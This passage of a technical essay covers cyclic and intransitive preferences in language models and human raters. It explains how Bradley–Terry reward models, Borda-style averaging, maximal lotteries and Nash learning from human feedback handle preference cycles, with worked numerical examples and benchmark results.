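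For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues calculated two *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a hypothesis that allowed any pattern of choices, and the other did the same for a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence of intransitivity, ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

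Song and colleagues suspect that the extra training contributed to the failures. This is possible, but a model can also avoid failing by having hardly any preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked whichever gamble came first would be recorded as choosing each one half the time, which a mixture of rankings easily explains. A mixture was also consistently the best explanation of the base models' choices, as it would be if they were choosing almost at random. The chat versions may have failed more often partly because their preferences were more definite.

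In a newer study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. When the two investments were identical, several models nearly always picked the same label, so Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and removed the effect of position.

They then looked at sets of three investments where a model's first two choices implied the third. For 11 of the 12 models, the third choice matched the implied one at least 95% of the time, and for four it always did. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%. So cycles were rare, but the task was unlikely to produce them. The investments differed in only two numbers, and a model that traded return against risk at a constant rate would never produce a cycle. Moral choices usually involve more considerations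 and no agreed rate for trading them off.

### Jokes, cities and a runaway car

Chawla and colleagues tested seven language models on a wider range of questions. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task used characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, so there were 1,225 pairs per task. The models saw each pair several times, in both orders and with four different wordings, and the options were labeled with random letters.

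Chawla and colleagues used strong stochastic transitivity to test whether a single noisy ranking could explain each model's choices. They measured how far each model fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, and simulated how large the shortfalls would be if the model had one ranking and made random mistakes. The simulation did not assume the Bradley–Terry formula or any other particular kind of noise. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every case, even when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately. In that separate analysis, the average shortfall on the moral dilemmas was about 3 to 9 percentage points larger than noise would produce.

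Some of these failures were circles, including GPT-OSS 20B's circle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman. But a model can fail the strong test without choosing in a circle, as Bob's adviser does, so these results don't mean that the models usually chose in circles.

To explain the failures, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each language model's choices. In this mixture, the language model picks one of its rankings at random for each comparison and then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, except that it sometimes picks either option with equal probability. The table shows roughly how many rankings each language model seemed to use. The numbers aren't whole because rarely used rankings count for less.

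| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

A mixture of rankings will always fit the data better than a single ranking, so Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and populations.

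They suggest that a language model may be more like a "parliament of thoughts" than a single agent. It learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from annotators who may apply different standards to the same comparison. The human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the first.

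### Does the mixture explain the circles?

The prediction test is good evidence against a single ranking but weaker evidence for a mixture, because Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single rankings. Every explanation they tested assumed transitive preferences. A rule that produces truly cyclic preferences, like the one Tversky's student described, might have predicted the choices just as well.

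The rankings in the mixture needn't be systems of value, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. These can't all be reasonable views, because a city's population is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and some of the rankings behind the moral choices may be confusion too. The researchers admit that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models, and that mistakes linked across comparisons could look much the same.

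Switching between rankings can't explain why Gemma 4 31B fails the test for a single noisy ranking on the moral dilemmas. It fails by about 3 percentage points on average, even though the mixture gives it just one ranking.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger language models have more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles. They described each model's preferences with a single utility scale plus noise, the kind of description that Chawla and colleagues reject.

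The two findings can both be true, because cycles can become rarer while the percentages still fail the strong test, as with Bob's adviser. Coherence may also improve faster on some questions than on others. Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested, had almost no excess shortfall on city populations, but its excess shortfall on moral dilemmas was among the three highest, at about 9 percentage points. A larger model may know more about cities, whereas knowing more doesn't settle whose life to protect. But seven models from several families are too few to measure the effect of size.

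Inconsistency also matters when language models act as judges. Developers often ask one model to compare other models' answers because this is cheaper than asking people. Yi Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by Chawla and colleagues, found that such judges' preferences can be intransitive. If a developer ranks several models by how often each one beats a fixed opponent, the ranking can depend on the choice of opponent. Thoma's estate agent could similarly influence which apartment she rented. Other researchers have tried to repair the rankings or remove circular comparisons from the data used to train judges. They generally treat these circles as errors, whereas Chawla and colleagues think some contain information about different standards.

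### One circle, several standards

If the mixture explanation is right for even some of these circles, a circle in the data need not be a circle in any one standard of value. GPT-OSS 20B may use one ranking when it spares the old woman and another when it sacrifices her, with no circle in either. Similarly, suppose Thoma thinks only about size on a third of days, only about the view on another third, and only about her commute on the rest. She will then choose Lake over Garden, Brick over Lake, and Garden over Brick two-thirds of the time each, although her preferences are never circular.

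A developer should therefore try to find out whether a cycle comes from several standards, because such a cycle may disappear once someone decides which standard applies. Averaging the choices also hides that each user gets only one answer. Two people who ask a model about the same dilemma may get answers based on different rankings, and each may reasonably want to know which ranking the model used.

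The mixture explanation doesn't refute Temkin, who thinks that a person can consider everything relevant to each comparison, never change their mind, and still judge correctly that the options form a circle. To find such a person, we could look for someone who makes every choice in the circle more consistently than a mixture allows. In a circle of three, a mixture of rankings can produce the circular choices at most 67% of the time on average, so someone who made each of the three choices 90% of the time could not just be switching between rankings.

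But the limit rises with the length of the circle, for the same reason that longer series strengthen the illusion Hájek and Rabinowicz describe. With the 26 lives from agony to a hangnail, someone could make each choice in the circle 95% of the time while always following one transitive ranking or another. This makes the circles in spectrum arguments especially hard to distinguish from a mixture of transitive rankings.

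## What does a standard reward model do with cyclic comparisons?

A cycle in the comparisons may come from raters who disagree, from one rater who uses several standards, or from a value that really is cyclic. The reward model receives the same data in each case and has to give each answer a single score. No set of scores can match a cycle, but training still produces scores, and developers then use them to train the language model.

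### Fitting scores to a circle

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the basis of the standard reward model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the formula for the chance that a rater picks A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only A's lead over B matters. A lead of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that would have made the raters' actual choices most probable, which are the scores with the highest log-likelihood:

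log-likelihood = the sum, over all comparisons, of log P(winner beats loser)

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which raters pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The formula predicts two-thirds only when the preferred option's score is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The three score differences would then add up to about 2.08. But the differences from A to B, B to C, and C back to A always add up to zero, so no set of scores can match all three comparisons.

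Training therefore settles on a compromise. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with the best-fitting scores, the formula predicts the same number of wins for each answer as that answer actually had. If the formula predicted too few wins for A, raising A's score slightly would make the data more probable.

In the equal cycle, each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall. Only equal scores predict this for all three answers. The reward model therefore gives them the same score, just as it would if raters had tossed a coin each time, and the scores don't show the cycle.

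Under Raheja and Pochhi's formula for ideal training on these scores, the language model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Equal scores leave the three answers in their old proportions. But real scores contain small errors, and a weak penalty magnifies them. If β is 0.1 and one answer leads by 0.1 through chance, its probability relative to the others is multiplied by 2.7.

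### When the circle is uneven

Real cycles are rarely so symmetrical. Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times, and pick A over B 60 times, B over C 90 times, and C over A 60 times. A wins 100 comparisons in total, B wins 130 and C wins 70. The scores that predict these totals are about 0.42 for B, 0 for A and −0.42 for C.

| Comparison | What raters chose | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
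| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 90% | 70% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The reward model scores B above A and A above C, although most raters preferred A to B and C to A. Any ranking has to contradict at least one majority in a cycle, but this one contradicts two. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A would each have contradicted only one.

Every prediction in the table is about 20 percentage points too low. The fitted model has to match each answer's total wins, so if it gives A 20 too few wins against B, it has to give A 20 too many against C. The same applies to B and C, so when the three answers are compared equally often, every prediction in the cycle is too low by the same amount. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) makes a similar split for any number of answers, between a part of the preferences that scores can represent and a remainder that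 contains the non-transitive structure.

Training the language model then turns B's moderate lead into near-certainty. If the model gave the three answers equally often before training and β is again 0.1, it will give B about 98.5% of the time, A 1.5%, and C almost never. With no penalty, it would always give B, even though 60% of raters preferred A to B.

### Borda's method of counting votes

B gets the highest score because it won the most comparisons overall. Its 90–10 win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

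The Borda count is a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A candidate's total is therefore the number of one-on-one comparisons it wins, summed over all voters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count if every pair is equally likely to come up and the model can give each answer any score.

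The proof uses Kim and colleagues' condition that predicted win totals equal actual totals. If B has a higher score than A, the formula predicts that B will do better than A against every other rival and win more than half of their direct comparisons. B's predicted total is therefore higher, so B must have won more comparisons.

Ranking answers by their average performance has some merit because it uses the size of each majority, which Condorcet's one-on-one contests ignore. It also favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can seem like "the safe average", even apart from training meant to make them cautious.

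But averaging can give bad results when raters apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of comparison did so 25.1% of the time.

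They also trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range can reveal a conflict between standards. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the figure to 13.4%. This treats disagreement as a reason for caution, which makes sense for harmful requests but less so for questions of taste.

### The result depends on what else was compared

An answer's total depends on which other answers it is compared with, so the ranking of A and B can change even if nobody changes their mind about A and B. Suppose developers add four rewordings of one answer to the uneven example. Each rewording does as well as the original against the other answers and wins half its comparisons with the other versions. Raters again compare each pair 100 times.

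| Answers compared | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 | 130 | 70 | B |
| The same, plus four rewordings of B | 340 | 330 | 110 | A |
| The same, plus four rewordings of A | 300 | 290 | 310 | C |

A developer can make any of the three rank first by choosing which answers to reword. This can also happen by accident, because language models often write the answers that raters compare and may produce many versions of the same one.

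In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) used descriptions of Paris to test how near-copies affect a reward model. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, which gave different weight to food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the reward model gave its highest average score to those about romance. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art had the highest average score.

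Their remedy is to give each answer less weight the more closely it resembles others in the data, and with this weighting the scores hardly changed. They don't claim to know how common the problem is in practice, and the case study used one question and simulated raters. The remedy also does not resolve the cycle, because the new scores rank answers by a weighted average of their wins.

The scores also depend on how often raters see each pair. Suppose the percentages in the uneven example stay the same, but raters compare B with C only 10 times instead of 100. The best scores become about 0.2 for C, 0 for A and −0.2 for B, reversing the original ranking. The reward model now puts C above B, although 90% of raters preferred B, because so few of the comparisons are between B and C.

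If the raters' choices fitted the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, neither change would matter, apart from chance, because the same scores would predict every pair correctly however often each pair came up. When no scores can fit every pair, the mix of comparisons determines which pairs the scores predict badly, so whoever chooses the comparisons has much the same influence as Thoma's estate agent.

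Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They show that serving this user can leave real users much less satisfied on average than they could be. If developers sample the two answers in a pair together rather than independently, the shortfall can be unlimited. They add that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, also in effect use Borda scores.

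### Would a more detailed reward model help?

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real one first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and calculates the score from that, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. A more detailed embedding would let the model score more answers differently, but it still couldn't represent a cycle, because each answer would still get a single score.

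Dong and colleagues show that a standard reward model can't remove the cycle. They split the model's avoidable error exactly into two parts: *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that remain visible in the embedding but that no score can fit.

In the example with the equal cycle, each answer has two yes-or-no features. The first answer has only the first feature, the second has only the second, and the third has both. An embedding that records only the first feature represents the first and third answers identically, which hides the cycle. When the embedding records both features, all three answers are distinct, so the cycle is visible and the scores can't fit it.

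As embeddings become more detailed, the embedding loss falls, but the researchers' lower bound on the chance of meeting a cycle rises. They measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on artificial data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as expected, and their total was often lowest for a medium-sized embedding. The researchers conclude that the smallest and largest embeddings can both be poor choices. A similar result holds for direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

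The word "trade-off" can be misleading here, because adding detail to an embedding without removing any can't raise the reward model's lowest possible total error. The model could ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. In the example with two features, the extra detail moves error from one part to the other but leaves the total unchanged, because the best scores predict 50% for every pair with either embedding. When a more detailed embedding does worse overall, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect training or too little data about each answer.

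It is safer to conclude that some of the error comes from the preferences themselves. If a reward model misjudges a comparison that belongs to a cycle, improving how it represents the answers won't help, although developers may assume it will.

### Which principles of voting does the method break?

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, test voting methods against simple principles. Several researchers have tested the Bradley–Terry method in the same way.

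| Principle | What it requires | Does the method satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes it less likely to be chosen | Yes |
| Pareto optimality | If everyone prefers A to B, A scores higher | Yes if scores are free, but not always if they depend on an embedding |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority verdicts form a ranking, the scores follow it | No |
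| Robustness to clones | Adding a near-copy of an answer hardly changes the scores | No |

The third principle concerns cases with no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores matching the majority's preferences always exist in such cases, but training may not find them. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. But the reward model scores B above A, because B wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, including all five against C, while A wins 6 of 10.

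So the method can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. However, Kim and colleagues report a result by Jiancong Xiao and others that the method can satisfy this principle under a practical assumption about labelling. Dong and colleagues describe the assumption as having a single person judge each comparison, which is common in real datasets.

Violating Pareto optimality is more surprising, because it means scoring an answer above one that every rater prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, even if each rater's preferences also follow such a sum. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the result to principles instead of people. If the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward model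 can give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

Their explanation is that training can put only a limited total weight on the features. Suppose a rater cares a little about detail and a lot about tone. Answer A is far more detailed than B and C, which are nearly identical except that B has a slightly better tone and slightly less detail than C. The rater prefers A to both, and B to C. Because two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, training puts nearly all the weight on detail and gets the comparison between B and C wrong. With a single rater, this happens only if the weights are explicitly limited. Disagreement among raters can have the same effect as an explicit limit, because large weights would make the formula too confident about comparisons on which the raters are divided.

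More flexible formulas don't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the method can still violate Pareto optimality with polynomials of any fixed degree and, within certain limits on the weights, with simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. In an idealised setting, they restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums by choosing comparisons that evenly cover all kinds of difference between answers, but the scores can still contradict a consistent majority. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that satisfies both principles for weighted sums, but when the majorities form a cycle, it too has to go against one of the majorities.

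### Is this a correction or a loss?

Someone who thinks "better" is transitive can largely welcome the loss of cycles when a reward model gives each answer a single score. On that view, a cycle contains at least one mistaken comparison or combines the judgments of people who disagree, so it was never part of what the model should learn. Developers who use the model to find the best answer would then have no reason to preserve the cycle.

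But the Bradley–Terry method can remove a circle without correcting the mistake behind it. Critics of spectrum arguments reject a particular judgement, such as the trade-off premise or the severity premise. When raters compare the pairs equally often, the method instead adjusts every judgement in a three-answer circle by the same amount, whichever one was wrong. It also treats departures from the scores as random noise. Neither that kind of noise nor disagreement alone can explain the uneven example, because its three percentages average 70%, above the 67% limit for a mixture of rankings. At least some of the raters must be choosing in a circle. If they are mistaken, their mistakes follow a pattern that the method isn't designed to find.

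Handfield's series of twelve pains, from torture to a mosquito bite, shows how much a reward model's scores can depend on which pairs are compared. Suppose that 90% of raters think each pain is better than the next two in the series but worse than all the later ones. If developers collect only comparisons between neighbouring pains, the data contain no cycle, and the reward model gives torture the highest score and the mosquito bite the lowest. If they collect every pair equally often, torture scores in the bottom three and the mosquito bite in the top three. Developers in effect adopt the trade-off premise when they compare only neighbours and the severity premise when they compare every pair, though they may never have considered either.

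Someone who thinks that value itself can be cyclic must regard the result as a loss of information. Raheja and Pochhi also say that turning comparisons into scores discards "relational information". In the equal cycle, all of that information is lost, because the scores are the same as if the raters had no preferences. This loss may do little harm while all three answers are available, because a rule such as the uncovered set would also permit any of them.

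The information lost in the scores matters more when the system has fewer answers to choose from. If the uneven example reflects how good the answers really are, a system that can give only A or C should give C, which raters preferred. A system that follows the scores will give A, and the scores would not show that raters preferred C.

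## Can a system be trained on a cyclic target?

A developer who wants to keep the information in a cycle has to replace the single score with a model that can represent cycles. The developer also needs a new training goal, because a cycle has no best answer for the language model to learn to give. Researchers have proposed ways to do both, and some of the mathematics is sixty years old.

### Giving each answer a vector

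A *preference model* takes two answers as input and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it evaluates each pair separately. But this is slow, since comparing 100 answers with each other takes 4,950 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 100. The prediction can also depend on which answer comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a *general preference model*, which gives each answer a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. If A's vector is (A₁, A₂) and B's is (B₁, B₂), then:

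lead of A over B = A₁ × B₂ − A₂ × B₁

A lead translates into a chance of winning as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula for the lead is *skew-symmetric*, which means that swapping A and B changes only the lead's sign. So if A has a 60% chance of beating B, B has a 40% chance of beating A.

The formula allows cycles. If each vector is drawn as a hand of length 1 on a clock face, each answer beats any answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. With A at 12 o'clock, B at 8 and C at 4, B is a third of a turn anticlockwise from A, C is a third of a turn from B, and A is a third of a turn from C. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a lead of 0.87, or a 70% chance of winning.

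Hands of different lengths can represent uneven cycles. No single scores could fit the previous section's uneven example, in which A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% and C beats A 60%. These vectors match all three figures:

| Answer | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −2.71 | 0.41 |
| C | −2.71 | −0.41 |

A's lead over B is 1 × 0.41 − 0 × (−2.71) = 0.41, which gives 60%. The same calculation gives B a lead of 2.22 over C, or 90%, and C a lead of 0.41 over A, or 60%.

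The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where the second number is 1 for every answer, so the lead is A₁ − B₁, the difference between two scores. In practice, the general model gives each answer several pairs of numbers and adds up the leads from each pair, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per answer, the formula can represent any set of leads.

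They also built four sets of cyclic comparisons from an existing collection of answers rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while a reward model got between 50% and 63% right. The reward model's result is better than it looks, because a model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test reused answers from the training data, though in different pairs.

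### An answer that beats the whole cycle

Suppose a fourth answer, D, is plainly better than A, B and C. On the clock face, all three would have to lie within half a turn of D in the same direction, but they are spread evenly around the circle. So a model with two numbers per answer can represent the cycle or D's superiority, but not both.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four numbers are enough for some cases like this, but that whatever the fixed length of the vectors, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their remedy is to bring back the ordinary score alongside the vector:

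lead of A over B = (A's score − B's score) + cyclic part

The vectors are limited in length, which caps the size of the cyclic part, so a high enough score lets D beat everything in the cycle. This is sensible because even someone who thinks that "better" is sometimes cyclic will want a model to learn that a correct answer beats three wrong ones.

### Training as a game

Even a perfect preference model doesn't determine which answer a language model should give. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice as a game between two players. Each player chooses a *policy*, which sets how often it gives each answer. Each player then draws an answer from its policy, and a rater picks the better one. Training aims for a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player could do better by switching to another policy.

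Because the game treats both players alike, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival policy. Kim and colleagues point out that social choice theorists call such a policy a *maximal lottery*. One always exists, even when every answer loses to some other answer.

In the uneven example, the lottery has to win at least half the time against a rival who always gives A, one who always gives B and one who always gives C. When both players give the same answer, each wins half the time, so against each rival only the other two answers matter.

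| Rival always gives | The lottery is ahead when it gives | It is behind when it gives | So it must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, by 10 points | B, by 10 points | C at least as often as B |
| B | A, by 10 points | C, by 40 points | A at least four times as often as C |
| C | B, by 40 points | A, by 10 points | B at least a quarter as often as A |

The lottery meets all three conditions only if it gives A four times as often as B, and B as often as C. It therefore gives A two-thirds of the time, and B and C one-sixth of the time each. It wins exactly half the time against each of the three rivals, and so against any mixture of them.

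Training on the single scores instead led the language model to give B about 98.5% of the time. A rival that always gave A would beat that model 60% of the time. The lottery favours A because only C beats A, and B beats C so heavily that giving one B for every four As is enough to stop a rival from gaining by always giving C.

### What the lottery gets right and wrong

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that if one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. Unlike a reward model's ranking, the lottery doesn't depend on how many near-copies an answer has. If four rewordings of B are added, the five versions split B's one-sixth chance, and A keeps its two-thirds.

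How often raters see each pair also doesn't matter, as long as there is enough data to learn the percentages. Munos and colleagues note that with limited data, a preference model can be less accurate about pairs that raters seldom see.

Halpern and colleagues also compare the average user satisfaction a rule achieves with the highest average possible. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the maximal lottery has almost the smallest worst-case shortfall of any rule that uses only anonymous comparisons.

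However, the lottery can give an answer less often when that answer becomes more popular. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*. If raters come to like B more, so that it beats C 99% of the time instead of 90%, the lottery gives B 14.5% of the time, down from 16.7%. Kim and colleagues list this kind of failure among the method's drawbacks.

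They also object that the lottery doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. With only two answers, the one preferred by a 51% majority wins every time, and if two raters change sides, the other answer can win every time instead. Munos and colleagues stress that the lottery is much steadier than a single score near an evenly balanced cycle, because small changes in opinion shift its probabilities only slightly. So whether randomising protects minorities depends on whether their favourite answer belongs to a cycle.

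### Kreweras and Fishburn

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the maximal lottery to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently and studied it in more detail in 1984. Economists and others have since rediscovered it several times. Kreweras's version counts only which option wins each comparison, so it would give A, B and C one-third each in our example, even though B beats C with 90% and the other two wins are with 60%.

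Fishburn had also developed a theory of utility that allows cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a forerunner of general preference models. Expected utility theory compares two lotteries by the difference between their expected utilities. Fishburn replaced that difference with a skew-symmetric function of the two lotteries. The function takes every pair of prizes, one from each lottery, and averages how strongly the person prefers the first to the second. Expected utility theory is the special case where the strength of preference is always a difference in utility.

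Suppose Thoma's three preferences about apartments are equally strong. According to Fishburn's theory, she is indifferent between any one of the apartments and a lottery that gives her a one-third chance of each. She doesn't prefer any available option to that lottery, so even an agent with cyclic preferences can have an option that nothing beats, as long as lotteries count as options.

The theory can also avoid the contradiction in Carlsmith's argument about fruit, in which an agent seemed bound to prefer each of two coin tosses to the other. If her preferences are equally strong, Fishburn's method averages two wins and two losses, so she is indifferent. But this requires rejecting the principle that a lottery is better if it gives her something better however the coin lands.

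### Training that goes round in circles

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that when we can list all the options, a computer can quickly find a maximal lottery with linear programming, a standard technique. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers have to approach the lottery gradually through training.

The simplest method is to train each new version of the model to beat the last one. If the target is cyclic, this never settles. The best reply to a model that always gives B is to give A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B again. The answer users get then depends on when the developer stops training. Even with smaller steps, the model may circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

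One remedy is to train each version to beat the average of all earlier versions. The versions may keep changing, but their average approaches the equilibrium. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reports a similar result for a method that trains the model against itself. To use the average, though, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each answer, which is expensive with large language models.

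Munos and colleagues therefore change the game by penalising both players for moving away from the language model's starting behaviour. Each version trains against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium and that the latest version approaches it, so there is no need to store earlier versions. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each answer directly, which isn't true of a neural network.

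The penalty also moves the equilibrium. The table shows what happens in our example if the model gave the three answers equally often before training.

| Strength of penalty | A | B | C | Highest win rate for any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 19% | 15% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 39% | 13% | 52.6% |

With the stronger penalty, a rival that always gives A has a slight advantage. A weaker penalty keeps the result closer to the maximal lottery but slows training. By Munos and colleagues' formula, a penalty one-tenth as strong needs about 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same accuracy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to image generators, adds another penalty for moving too far from the previous version in a single round.

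Munos and colleagues tried several versions of their method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from the best version to those from ordinary training with a reward model about 60% of the time. The choice of training opponent mattered a great deal. A model trained only against itself roughly tied with ordinary training, and one trained only against the starting model won just 15% of the time. The researchers say they weren't trying to show that their method is superior, since the two approaches relied on different models of the raters' preferences.

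### Moving from each answer to a better one

Koriyama and Liang's method starts with an answer from the original language model and moves to another at random, favouring answers that raters prefer to the current one. It then repeats this from the new answer. The probability of each answer settles quickly, even when the preferences are cyclic, because the method doesn't use a game and so doesn't have to keep adjusting to an opponent.

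However, they don't settle on the maximal lottery. If the original model gives our three answers equally often and the chance of each move is proportional to the raters' odds, the process ends up giving A 37% of the time, B 42% and C 21%. A rival that always gave B would beat it about 55% of the time.

Koriyama and Liang think the game is too pessimistic, since it prepares the language model for an opponent who may not exist. They also give an example where their approach helps a user directly. Three annotators rank three answers in a Condorcet cycle, and one annotator keeps asking for new answers until she gets her favourite. On average, she needs three answers if the system draws them from the maximal lottery, and two if it always moves to the answer that most annotators prefer to the last one.

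The paper proves that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, its method and Nash learning give nearly the same result, and both stay close to ordinary training with a reward. The first round of training has almost the same effect as using a reward, and the cycles begin to matter in the second. This suggests two rounds may be enough to get most of the benefit. The evidence so far comes from theory and a simulation with 20 options, not from a language model.

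### Do the benchmark gains come from cycles?

Methods that can represent cycles often do better on standard tests. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure how often a preference model identifies the better answer. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a trained language model's answers with a fixed opponent's. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

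| Method | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, small model | RewardBench | 82.3% | 74.9% with a single score |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger model | RewardBench | 91.9% | 90.6% with a single score |
| Huang and colleagues, small model | RewardBench 2 | 57.6% | 56.4% with vectors only, 55.9% with a single score |
| Huang and colleagues, larger model | RewardBench 2 | 71.0% | 70.1% with vectors only or a single score |
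| Huang and colleagues, after training a language model | Arena-Hard | 46.8% | 42.1% with vectors only, 40.9% with a single score |
| Umer and colleagues, after training a language model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 56.5% | 41.9% with a single score |

None of these tests measures how well a system handles cycles, so the gains could have other causes. A vector can record more about an answer than a single number, which may help even if raters' preferences are transitive. The advantage on RewardBench was also much smaller with the larger model.

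When Zhang and colleagues used their preference model to train a language model, the language model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose, but its answers got longer. After correction for length, it often did worse than a language model trained with single scores. In one comparison, the raw win rate rose from 42.1% to 45.6%, while the corrected rate fell from 40.0% to 36.1%.

Huang and colleagues' gains on RewardBench 2 are small enough to treat with caution. With one setting of the larger model, removing a limit that their theory requires on the vectors raised the average by 0.6 points, compared with the 0.85-point gain they report over a single score.

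Their method for training the language model also gives the cyclic part less than its full weight. It starts with the ordinary scores and adds the cyclic part gradually, which makes training more stable. In round t, it multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round. By the third round, which produced the Arena-Hard result, the cyclic part has 42% of its full weight and the score part has 158%.

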